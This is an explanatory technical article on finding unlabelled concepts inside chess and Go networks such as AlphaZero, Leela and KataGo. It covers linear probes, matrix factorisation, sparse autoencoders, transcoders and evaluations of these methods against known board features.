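# Finding concepts in chess and Go networks without human labels

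## Chess and Go networks, and what counts as a concept inside them

Several of the strongest chess and Go programs use neural networks that learned the game by playing against themselves. Nobody taught these networks what a pin is or why doubled pawns can be weak, and their play sometimes differs from what human experts recommend. What they learned is stored in millions of unlabelled numerical weights. Researchers try to identify it by analysing the numbers a network computes as it evaluates a position. Early work checked for concepts that chess players had already named. Later work looks for patterns in the numbers without starting from named concepts, which is more ambitious but produces results that are much harder to judge, because there is no list of correct concepts to compare them with.

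### How the programs choose a move

Nearly all of these programs descend from AlphaZero. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, described a DeepMind program that began from random play, with no knowledge of the game beyond its rules, and within 24 hours reached a superhuman level at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. It has two parts, a neural network and a search. The network takes a position $s$ and returns a pair,

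$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The policy $\mathbf{p}$ gives a probability to every possible move. The value $v$ is the expected result, on a scale from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win.

The search, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, grows a tree of continuations from the current position. Each pass walks down the tree, choosing a move at every step, until it reaches a position that the tree does not yet contain. It adds that position, runs the network on it, and averages the resulting value into the record of every move along the path. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced the Go program KataGo, gives the rule for choosing: take the move $c$ with the highest

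$$V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here $V(c)$ is the average value found so far below the move, $P(c)$ is the move's policy probability, and $N(c)$ is the number of passes that have gone through it. Suppose a position has two legal moves. Move A has a policy probability of 0.8, an average value of 0.60 and 97 passes. Move B has a policy probability of 0.2, an average value of 0.40 and 3 passes. A scores about 0.69 and B about 0.95, so the next pass goes to B despite its lower average value. If that average stays at 0.40, B gets four passes in a row before A leads again. When time runs out, AlphaZero plays the move with the most passes.

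In training, AlphaZero plays both sides, with 800 passes per move, and adjusts its weights to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $z$ is how the game ended and $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the share of passes each move received. The last term keeps the weights small. The middle term is the interesting one for anyone hunting for concepts: it trains the policy to guess in a single step what the search took 800 passes to work out, which pushes some look-ahead into the network itself.

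Most concept studies examine the network without the search. The network alone is strong enough to be worth studying. In *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), a network from the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero solved 93.5% of 10,000 chess puzzles by playing its top policy move with no search. A plan that takes several moves to unfold may still depend on the search tree, so *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) used the network and the tree together.

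### The networks under study

DeepMind has not released AlphaZero, so outsiders mostly work on its open-source relatives. Leela Chess Zero (Leela, or Lc0) is a volunteer project that rebuilt AlphaZero for chess. Its early networks, like AlphaZero's, were convolutional, meaning each layer updates a square from the squares next to it. As Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024) points out, information about a piece on h8 then needs at least seven layers to reach a1, which is awkward because a bishop can cross the board in one move.

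Leela's newer networks are transformers, the architecture behind large language models, with one token (a vector of numbers) for each of the 64 squares. An attention layer lets any square draw information from any other in one step. The Leela developers added a learned bias that depends on the board position, so the network can treat squares a knight's or bishop's move apart as close together. Their BT4 network has 15 layers, 1,024 numbers per square and 191 million parameters. On policy alone, it is 270 Elo points stronger than their best convolutional network, which means an expected score of about 83% in a match between them.

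The change also makes the network easier to interpret, since every number now belongs to a square. When the Lc0 developers plotted which squares the attention heads connect, they found that most heads follow the moves of a particular piece. One head in layer 10 linked a black knight on d4 to f6, a square the knight cannot reach. The developers guess that the head uses a shortcut, checking that the piece is of the right type and that some piece could move that distance, but not that this particular piece could.

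The Maia networks instead learn from human games to predict the move a person of a given rating would play. The original Maia was a set of convolutional networks, one per rating band, and Maia-2 merged them into one model. Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues built on the same square-by-square transformer design as Leela, predicts the human move 57.1% of the time. Because the Maia networks learn from human play, the patterns in them are poor candidates for knowledge that only machines have, but the networks are a useful comparison for Leela.

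The two open Go programs are Leela Zero, a volunteer replication of AlphaZero's method, and KataGo, which follows the same recipe with far less computation. By Wu's figures, KataGo's main run took about 1.4 GPU-years, while AlphaZero's Go run took 41 years of computing on Google's specialised chips. Unlike AlphaZero, KataGo receives some hand-chosen, Go-specific inputs, and in training it must predict the final score and which player will own each point of the board. Finding a representation of territory in KataGo is therefore weak evidence about what networks learn from self-play alone, because Wu deliberately trained KataGo to predict territory.

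Leela Zero and the KataGo of that period were convolutional, as *Adversarial policies in Go* notes. KataGo's networks have names such as b18c384, which *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) explains as 18 blocks of layers and 384 channels, meaning 384 numbers per board point. KataGo has since also released a transformer, according to *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis.

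### Activations, layers and the residual stream

These networks compute in layers, each of which takes a list of numbers and produces another. The list a layer produces for a given board position is its activation, and a single entry in the list is a neuron. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) studies a chess network with 20 such layers, each a block of two convolutions. Every layer outputs 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 in all.

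The layers do not start afresh each time. From the second layer on, AlphaZero's network computes

$$\mathbf{z}^{l} = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\mathbf{z}^{l-1} + g^{l}(\mathbf{z}^{l-1})\right)$$

so layer $l$ copies the previous activation $\mathbf{z}^{l-1}$, adds its own contribution $g^l$, and sets negative entries to zero (that is all ReLU does). Transformers have the same copy-and-add structure, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Later layers read from it and write to it. Because the total carries over, a pattern written in layer 4 can still be there in layer 12, and a researcher can add something to the stream or take something out halfway through. The picture of a plain sum is slightly idealised. AlphaZero clips the total at every layer, and Leela's transformers rescale it after each addition.

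### Concepts as directions

McGrath and colleagues define a concept broadly, as any function that assigns a number to a position. One example is "White has the bishop pair", which is 1 if White has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop and 0 otherwise. Another is a score for how mobile the pieces are. This definition works well when someone supplies a list of functions but doesn't help without one, because infinitely many functions qualify and almost all of them are useless. Schut and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a concept must be a unit of knowledge that one player can pass to another, who then plays better. They also distinguish static concepts, which can be seen in a single position, from dynamic ones such as plans, which can be seen only in a sequence of positions.

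Both groups assume that the network stores a concept as a direction in activation space. If $\mathbf{w}$ is the direction for the bishop pair, the dot product $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z}$ should be large for positions with the pair and small for positions without it. Schut and colleagues call this a strong assumption with a surprising amount of empirical support, and accept that they may miss concepts the network encodes another way.

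Individual neurons often don't correspond to single concepts, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts using the directions $(1, 0)$, $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, which are 120 degrees apart. If only one concept is present, the activation vector's dot product with that concept's direction is 1 and with each of the others is −½, so ignoring negative values identifies the concept correctly. If two concepts are present, the dot product for each is only ½, which makes the signal less clear. The scheme therefore suits concepts that seldom occur together. The first neuron has a non-zero value for all three concepts, so it would be hard to interpret on its own.

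BT4 represents each square with a vector of 1,024 numbers. Two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 1/32 between them, which makes them close to perpendicular. A layer can hold far more than 1,024 such directions, with a little interference between them. It is less certain how much chess networks use this capacity. McGrath and colleagues could predict many concepts from a small fraction of the neurons in a layer, which suggests that some channels specialise. But their method penalised the use of many neurons, and they suspect that it underrated concepts spread across many neurons, such as threats.

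### Probes, and why labels run out

The standard way to find the direction for a known concept is to train a probe, a simple model that predicts the concept from the activations. For the bishop pair, the procedure goes like this. Collect positions and let a short program label each one as having the pair or not. Balance the two groups, run every position through the network, and record the activation at one layer. Then fit weights $\mathbf{w}$ and a constant $b$ so that

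$$\sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{z} + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

comes out near 1 for the first group and near 0 for the second. The test is accuracy on positions the probe has not met. The fitted $\mathbf{w}$ points from "no bishop pair" towards "bishop pair", and researchers call a direction obtained in this way a concept activation vector.

McGrath and colleagues did this at every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training, using positions from 100,000 human games. Their concepts were the hand-written terms in the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, plus 116 of their own, such as forks, pins and contested files. They also ran two controls. In the first, they trained the probe on the raw board input to see what the network's computation had added. Simple piece counts fail this check because a probe can read them straight from the input.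 In the second, they trained the probe to predict random numbers, to make sure that it could not fit arbitrary values.

Linear probes found many human concepts in the network. From the tenth layer of a well-trained network, a probe accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. A probe could also tell whether the opponent was threatening mate, so the network was computing at least one move ahead without any search. Accuracy on many concepts began to climb at around 32,000 training steps, and a second training run gave similar results. Some concepts, a disproportionate number of them about pawns, never became readable. Others, including threats and material imbalance, peaked in an early layer and then faded. Either the later layers had used and discarded the information, or they had re-encoded it in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. The probe alone cannot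 distinguish these possibilities, which is a limit on the assumption that concepts are directions.

A good probe score also shows only a correlation. McGrath and colleagues say that a probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies the concept.

Fitting $\mathbf{w}$ requires a value of the concept for every training position, so somebody must first have thought of the concept, such as mobility, and written it down. If the network also tracks a feature of the position that no player has ever named, nobody can train a probe for it this way. In the terms of Schut and colleagues, labelled methods cover the overlap between what humans and machines represent, and leave out what only the machine represents.

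A probe's mistakes can hint at what a network represents. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where their probe of AlphaZero's network was furthest off in predicting the Stockfish score. In all 12 outliers where the probe rated White too highly, White could capture Black's queen. They interpreted this as a difference between the engines. Stockfish's search handles captures separately, so its evaluation function can leave out the imminent loss of a queen, whereas AlphaZero's network has to include it. This analysis still relied on a label, the Stockfish score, and what it found was already familiar to every chess player.

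To find concepts without human labels, researchers can start either from a network's activations, using methods such as matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders to break them into recurring parts, or from the choices made in the search tree.

### What to ask of an unlabelled direction

Such methods return vectors with no meaning attached. The most basic question is whether the pattern is in the activations at all. An algorithm set to find 500 directions will return 500 even if the data is noise, so it helps to test it on cases where the right answer is already known.

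Another question is whether a person can understand the direction. Researchers usually collect the positions where it is most active and look for what they have in common. Chess players are very good at finding similarities between positions, so they may see a pattern that the direction doesn't represent.

Observing the pattern cannot show whether the network uses it. A direction for the bishop pair could be easy to read and have no effect on any move. The test is to change the activation along that direction and see whether the output changes as expected. McGrath and colleagues did not run this test and saw two difficulties with it. The altered activation may be unlike anything the network normally produces, in which case the later layers may compute nonsense. Chess concepts are also interdependent. For example, if a queen shields its king from a piece that could capture the queen, moving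 the queen out of danger puts the king in check and changes much else about the position.

Testing whether a concept is new requires comparing it with what people already do, for instance with the activations that human games produce. A new concept can still be worthless, so the most demanding test is whether a student, such as another network or a grandmaster, plays better in unfamiliar positions after studying examples of it. Even if the student improves, some doubt remains about what the student learned, because a strong player may get better at a set of puzzles for reasons that have little to do with the vector used to select them.

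## How a dictionary of features is learned from activations

Every method in this section assumes that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of directions from a fixed list. The algorithm searches for the list and the weights at the same time. The methods differ in how long the list can be, how many of its entries can be active at once, and which part of the network's computation the sum has to reproduce.

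### Factorising AlphaZero's activations

In chess, this approach began with a preliminary experiment at the end of the AlphaZero study by McGrath and colleagues. They had probed the network for a list of named concepts, but worried that they might miss concepts that weren't on the list. So they also tried non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which other researchers had already used on image-recognition networks.

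McGrath and colleagues flattened a layer's 8×8×256 activation, so that each square became a row of 256 numbers, and looked for an approximation

$$\mathbf{Z} \approx \mathbf{\Omega}\mathbf{F}, \qquad \mathbf{Z}\in\mathbb{R}^{64\times 256},\quad \mathbf{\Omega}\in\mathbb{R}^{64\times 36},\quad \mathbf{F}\in\mathbb{R}^{36\times 256}$$

in which no entry of $\mathbf{\Omega}$ or $\mathbf{F}$ is negative. Each row of $\mathbf{F}$ is a factor, a pattern over the 256 channels that stays the same for every square of every position. Each row of $\mathbf{\Omega}$ gives the amount of every factor at one square. To find the factors, they stacked the activations of 10,000 random positions into a matrix of 640,000 rows and minimised the squared error of the approximation.

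Because the factors and their weights are never negative, the factors cannot cancel each other out. With three channels and the factors (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), a square with weights 3 and 1 has the activation (6, 1, 4). The method suits AlphaZero because its ReLU steps leave no negative numbers in the activations.

A column of $\mathbf{\Omega}$ holds one number per square, so it can be drawn as a heat map over the board. Reading the map assumes that the numbers stored at a square are about that square, which AlphaZero's architecture encourages but does not guarantee.

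McGrath and colleagues had 36 factors for each of 20 layers, or 720 in total. Some were easy to interpret. One showed the diagonal moves available to the player, and another showed the opponent's. In the first layer, these maps covered only moves of three squares or fewer towards the upper right of the board, so it evidently takes the network several layers to compute a full diagonal. A factor in layer 3 counted the opponent's pieces that could move to each square, which would be useful for calculating exchanges. Another seemed to rate the player's own moves, with a high weight on d2 in a position where the opponent had an undefended queen on that square.

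Most factors in the later layers remained unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggested that 36 may be the wrong number of factors, that the link between activations and squares may break down, or that the factors may be too complex to understand without tracing them back to earlier layers. This is a serious gap for finding new chess knowledge, since the factors the researchers could interpret describe how pieces move. They also considered their interpretations provisional until someone tested them quantitatively, ideally by changing the input.

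In their correlation analysis, they instead studied single neurons, computing each one's covariance with the presence of each piece on each square over 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games. The covariance is positive if the neuron tends to be more active when the piece is on that square. One neuron aligned with e4 responded to opposing central pawns in all 20 layers. Another responded to an opposing bishop in the centre at layer 1, but by the last layers it correlated with a knight on c3 attacking e4. A channel can therefore keep its meaning through the whole network or change it completely, which is a good reason to learn a separate dictionary for each layer.

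The analysis also found a misleading correlation. A first-layer neuron centred on e4 correlated with rooks on a1 and a8, even though it receives input only from the 3×3 block of squares around e4. The neuron actually responds to a pattern that occurs mostly in openings, when the rooks are still on their starting squares.

NMF needs non-negative activations, which Leela's transformers do not have. With 36 factors for 256 channels, it also compresses the activations, so it cannot separate all the concepts in a layer that stores more concepts than it has dimensions.

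### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) removes both restrictions. It can learn many more directions than the activation has dimensions, and instead limits how many are active on any one input. The intuition, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*, a paper defending SAEs, is that a large dataset may span many concepts, but a single item usually contains few of them. That seems reasonable for chess too, where one square of one position is involved in only a few of the motifs that exist.

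Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the activation at one square. The SAE computes

$$\mathbf{a} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the activation into a list $\mathbf{a}$ of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Each row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ works like a probe, except that nobody supplied labels for it. The decoder adds up the corresponding columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, which are the feature directions, to give the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. Training adjusts both parts to reduce

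$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{a} \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that sets how much sparsity matters.

Suppose a dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1.2, 1.6). The first two directions together reconstruct it perfectly with strengths 1.2 and 1.6, for an L1 penalty of 2.8. The third reconstructs it perfectly on its own with strength 2.0, for a penalty of 2.0, so minimizing the penalty favors the single feature. The directions must have a fixed length, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller, without using fewer features.

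The penalty also shrinks the strength of every active feature. If the third feature has strength $a$, the loss is $(2-a)^2 + \lambda a$, which is lowest at $a = 2 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the SAE gives 1.8 instead of the correct 2.0.

Later variants change how the SAE enforces sparsity. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest entries of $\mathbf{a}$, setting the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE has a learned threshold for each feature, sets values below it to zero, and leaves larger values unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.3 becomes 0 and a value of 0.9 stays 0.9, whereas a ReLU with a bias of −0.5 would reduce 0.9 to 0.4. BatchTopK applies the TopK limit to a whole batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more features than a simple one.

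### Reconstructing a computation

An SAE describes the state of the network at one point but doesn't directly show how the network computed that state. The newer sparse models instead approximate the computation in a transformer's attention layers and in its MLP layers, which process each square separately.

| Method | What it reads | What it has to reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | An activation | The same activation |
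| Transcoder | An MLP layer's input | That layer's output |
| Cross-layer transcoder | An MLP layer's input | A share of the output of that MLP layer and every later one |
| Lorsa | An attention layer's input at all squares | That layer's output |

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) gives a language-model example of this problem. Suppose a researcher finds that, on one input, a feature for Polish surnames before an MLP layer activates some SAE feature after it. This doesn't show whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether the Polish-surname feature sometimes fires without activating the later one. A transcoder lets researchers answer these questions more directly because its weights connect input to output for all inputs.

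For Leela, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, used the TopK form,

$$\mathbf{a} = \mathrm{TopK}(W_E\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_E), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}} = W_D\,\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_D$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the MLP's input and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ approximates its output. The formula is the same as an SAE's apart from the target.

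A cross-layer transcoder allows for a pattern that the network computes once and then adds to over several layers. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes it, each layer's features learn to predict contributions to all the downstream MLP outputs. The reconstruction at layer $l$ is then a sum,

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{l} = \sum_{l' \le l} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{l'\to l}\,\mathbf{a}^{l'}$$

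with a separate decoder for each pair of layers. A per-layer transcoder might need five similar features in five layers where this one needs only one.

Lorsa, short for low-rank sparse attention, does for attention what a transcoder does for an MLP. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced it. It replaces a layer's few attention heads with a very large number of simple ones, of which only a few are active at any square. Each head $h$ computes

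$$A^h = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(XW_Q^h)(XW_K^h)^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad a_i^h = \sum_{j} A_{ij}^h\,(\mathbf{w}_V^h\cdot\mathbf{x}_j)$$

Here $X$ holds the activations of all 64 squares, $d_h$ is the size of the head's internal vectors, and $A_{ij}^h$ is the share of its attention that square $i$ gives to square $j$. The head reads a single number from each square, takes the weighted average, and writes the result along one fixed direction $\mathbf{w}_O^h$. If a head at h7 gives 0.7 of its attention to a bishop on d3, where it reads the number 2, and 0.3 to another square, where it reads 0.5, its strength is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.55. About 90% of that comes from d3. An SAE trained on the attention layer's output would give the strength but wouldn't show which squares it came from.

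Lin and colleagues trained a transcoder and a Lorsa for each of the 15 layers of Leela's BT4 network. Each has 16,384 features, with 30 active per square, while the attention layers that the Lorsas replace have only 32 heads each. The training data was 800 million squares, or 12.5 million full boards, from games between people on Lichess. A dictionary learned from human games may include few features for patterns that arise mainly when engines play each other.

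Explained variance measures how accurate a reconstruction is, with 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. Every module scored above 0.6, with the Lorsas weakest in the middle layers. So in the worst cases, the dictionary could miss more than a third of the variation in a layer's output.

A transcoder may also predict a layer's output accurately without using the layer's own mechanism, a concern that the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) attributes to the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes many transcoder features in its subtitle as "neurons in disguise". If this were generally true of chess networks, much of the transcoder's added complexity would be unnecessary. However, players who rated Leela's features for Lin and colleagues found the transcoder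 features far more consistent than MLP neurons.

### How dictionaries go wrong

**Dead features** never activate. Training changes a feature only through the inputs on which it is active, so a feature that goes silent usually stays silent. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) typically counts a feature as dead after 10 million tokens without activity. Its remedy is an extra loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}} = \lVert \mathbf{e} - \hat{\mathbf{e}} \rVert_2^2, \qquad \mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$$

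where $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$ is an attempt to reconstruct the remaining error using only dead features, usually the 512 with the largest values. This gives them a training signal again and adds about 10% to the computation. Lin and colleagues used it for both of their model types, and *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts it to cross-layer transcoders.

The remedy is incomplete. In experiments on synthetic data, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found that dead features increased in BatchTopK SAEs limited to about 15 active features per input, and increased further in Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of different sizes. Many of these features did fire, but too rarely for the detection window. In chess, a feature for an unusual motif could be mistaken for a dead one.

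**Dense features** are active on a large share of all inputs. Lin and colleagues found them hard to interpret in Leela and could not tell whether the cause was the network itself, errors in the sparse model, concepts that need more than one direction, or people's limited understanding of whole-board patterns.

**Feature splitting** happens when several narrow features divide up what a person would call one concept. For instance, one Leela feature fired on 8.6% of the squares of the same colour as the player's king, and on no other squares. Either other features cover the remaining squares or the real concept is narrower than the description.

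**Absorption** is harder to spot. Suppose a network represents "knight" as (1, 0) and "fork" as (0, 1), so that a knight giving a fork has the activation (1, 1). Using both features gives an L1 penalty of 2. If the SAE learns a combined direction (0.71, 0.71), that feature can reconstruct the activation alone with a penalty of about 1.41. The "knight" feature then fires on every knight except the ones giving a fork. Someone looking at its top positions would call it a knight detector and would probably not notice that the forks are missing. TopK does not remove the incentive, because using one feature where two would be more accurate allows another feature to be active.

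Absorption happens because the loss favors short descriptions of the activations, just as it favored (0.6, 0.8) in the earlier example. The loss doesn't measure whether the network divides up the activations in the same way as the SAE.

Two SAEs trained on the same data with the same settings but different random seeds can also learn substantially different features. This complicates concept discovery, because a feature that appears in only one run may be a product of the training procedure.

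### Tests against random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) make the most direct challenge to SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They began with synthetic activations whose true features they knew. Each activation was a 100-dimensional vector that combined about 20 directions from a list of 3,200 random ones. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

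When all the directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK matched 3 of the 3,200 directions at a cosine similarity above 0.8.

In a more realistic version, some directions were common and many were rare. All four SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%. Almost all the directions they recovered were common ones. A good reconstruction score is therefore very weak evidence that the features are right.

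Real activations come without an answer key, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions they had partly frozen at random values. They did this on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. These are the results for a BatchTopK SAE on layer 12 of Gemma:

| Version | Explained variance | Detecting a concept with one feature | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
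| Decoder kept close to its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The detection score is the accuracy of a probe that reads a single feature, where guessing would score 0.50. The editing score measures whether changing the features can make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language people speak in Paris. Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe features and then use the descriptions to predict where each feature fires. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90, and the version kept close to its random start scored 0.88.

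These results undermine the usual metrics, but they don't show that SAE training achieves nothing. The trained SAE was significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at detection in 21 of 30 and at editing in 20 of 30.

The version that performed best was also the least random, because its directions could change as long as they kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a direction has practically no chance of matching a given real feature. But a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can also have a cosine of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that starting value, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the constraint still allows a great deal of learning. Reconstruction and editing were clearly worse when the decoder was fully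 frozen. The encoder could still learn when each feature should fire, which may be why the detection score held up.

Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a judgment of SAEs themselves. They did not test transcoders, the type of sparse model that Lin and colleagues applied to Leela. Researchers could easily repeat the control on a chess network by freezing part of the sparse model and asking players to rate its features alongside those of a fully trained model.

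### Replacing the encoder

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, trace much of the trouble to the encoder. An SAE guesses all the feature strengths in one step. Their method, ConSDL, solves a separate optimisation problem for each input,

$$\mathbf{a}(\mathbf{x}) = \arg\min_{\mathbf{a}\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\lVert \mathbf{x} - W_{\mathrm{dec}}\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert_1$$

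and then updates the dictionary using those strengths. This is sparse coding, an older technique that SAEs had replaced with something cheaper. ConSDL adds two steps. After the optimisation has chosen the active features, it recalculates their strengths without the penalty, which removes the shrinkage. It also penalises features that fire together and point in nearly the same direction.

To measure what the encoder loses, Choi and colleagues kept the dictionaries of trained SAEs fixed and recomputed the feature strengths. On synthetic data with about 3,000 true features, this raised the correlation between the recovered and true strengths from 0.83 to 0.98 for a ReLU SAE and from 0.86 to 0.95 for a TopK SAE. With about 12,000 features, the correlation hardly changed, because the dictionaries were wrong. TopK did very badly in this larger test, even though all the features were equally common,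 so its near-perfect score in the easier test of Korznikov and colleagues does not carry over to every setting. ConSDL recovered both the dictionary and the strengths almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings.

Choi and colleagues measured how well independent runs agree on real activations from two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, and two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. ConSDL's dictionaries had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 between runs, and its feature strengths had a correlation of 0.78. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the average of six kinds of SAE, and 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best SAE on each measure. ConSDL's individual features detected known concepts about as well as those of the leading SAEs.

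In the synthetic tests, methods whose results agreed more between runs also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for strengths. Agreement is therefore a useful check when the true features are unknown, though it doesn't prove that the learned features are real, since a method could make the same mistake every time. A researcher could easily apply this check to chess by training a second dictionary and seeing whether an interesting feature comes back.

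ConSDL also found narrower features. A small ConSDL dictionary had one feature for golden retrievers, while a larger one had six related features, including ones for fur, tails and puppies. This is usually called feature splitting, but Choi and colleagues count it as an advantage. A chess coach might likewise prefer separate features for six kinds of weak pawn to a single feature for all of them. Finding these narrower features takes more computation, and Choi and colleagues have not shown that the gains hold for much larger models.

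### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs failed to beat other methods in several evaluations, but argue that those evaluations tested SAEs on the wrong tasks. The negative results they review all come from language models, and in each case the researcher specified a concept beforehand. One large evaluation used 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. A classifier using SAE features did no better than one using the activations directly. Peng and colleagues find this unsurprising, because an SAE's reconstruction cannot contain more information than the original activations. In another evaluation, prompting a language model to include a concept worked better than steering it with an SAE feature.

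In the cited successes, researchers used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) without naming a concept in advance. They looked for what predicts clicks on news headlines, and for which concepts a language model represents while it completes a poem.

The argument fits chess networks fairly well. Leela can't be prompted, and for a concept like the bishop pair, a labelled probe is simpler and probably more accurate than an SAE. Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have named it in advance, even if it turns out to be familiar once it appears. Their examples support using an SAE to produce a list of candidates, but they don't show that any candidate is new to human experts, which is a much stronger claim and needs separate evidence.

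For this use of SAEs, the missing features in Korznikov and colleagues' results are a bigger problem than the spurious ones. Later tests can remove spurious features, though this takes time, but they can't recover missing ones. In the realistic synthetic data, the features that SAEs missed were mostly rare, and a concept that chess players have overlooked for centuries may well be rare too.

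## Tests where the right features are known in advance

Board games offer a more realistic test than synthetic activations, which have known features but don't come from a trained network. A short program can work out from a game's moves where every piece stands and whether any piece is pinned. Researchers can train a dictionary on a network that has learned the game and check the dictionary's features against those facts. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) did this in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, with more than 500 SAEs on each of two small language models, one for chess and one for Othello.

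### Models that never see the board

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained the chess model on 16 million human games from Lichess. The model reads a game as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predicts the next character. In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The Othello model learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. Both models are transformers with 8 layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers.

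Neither the chess model nor the Othello model is a strong player. The chess model won 46% of its games against Stockfish 16 at level 0, which Karvonen puts at roughly 1300 Elo, and the Othello model's training did not require it to learn which legal moves are good. Both models imitate transcripts, so they are unsuitable for finding superhuman knowledge. They are useful because they are not shown the board, and they more or less have to infer where the pieces are to predict legal moves reliably.

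There is good evidence that the chess model represents the board in its activations and uses it to choose moves. Karvonen's linear probes identified the contents of a square with 99.1% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for a model with random weights. Karvonen also subtracted the probe's direction for a piece from the activations when the model was about to move that piece. After this edit, 90.4% of the model's moves were legal on a board without the piece, up from 41.0%. A dictionary that fails to recover the board has therefore missed information that the model uses.

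### Two ways to score a dictionary

Karvonen and colleagues test what they call board state properties, which are functions that take a board and return 1 or 0. For chess, 768 of these each record whether a particular one of the 12 types of piece is on a particular one of the 64 squares. About 140 more concern legality and strategy, such as whether the player to move has a pinned piece or can capture en passant. Another 128 properties describe the discs in Othello, bringing the total to a little over 1,000.

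The SAEs read the residual stream after layer 6 and had 4,096 or 8,192 features. The first metric, coverage, measures how well single features match single properties. Since a feature has a strength and a property is either true or false, Karvonen and colleagues count feature $i$ as "on" when its strength $f_i$ exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum:

$$\phi_{i,t}(\mathbf{x}) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } f_i(\mathbf{x}) > t\, f_i^{\max}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

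They then compare each feature with each property using the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

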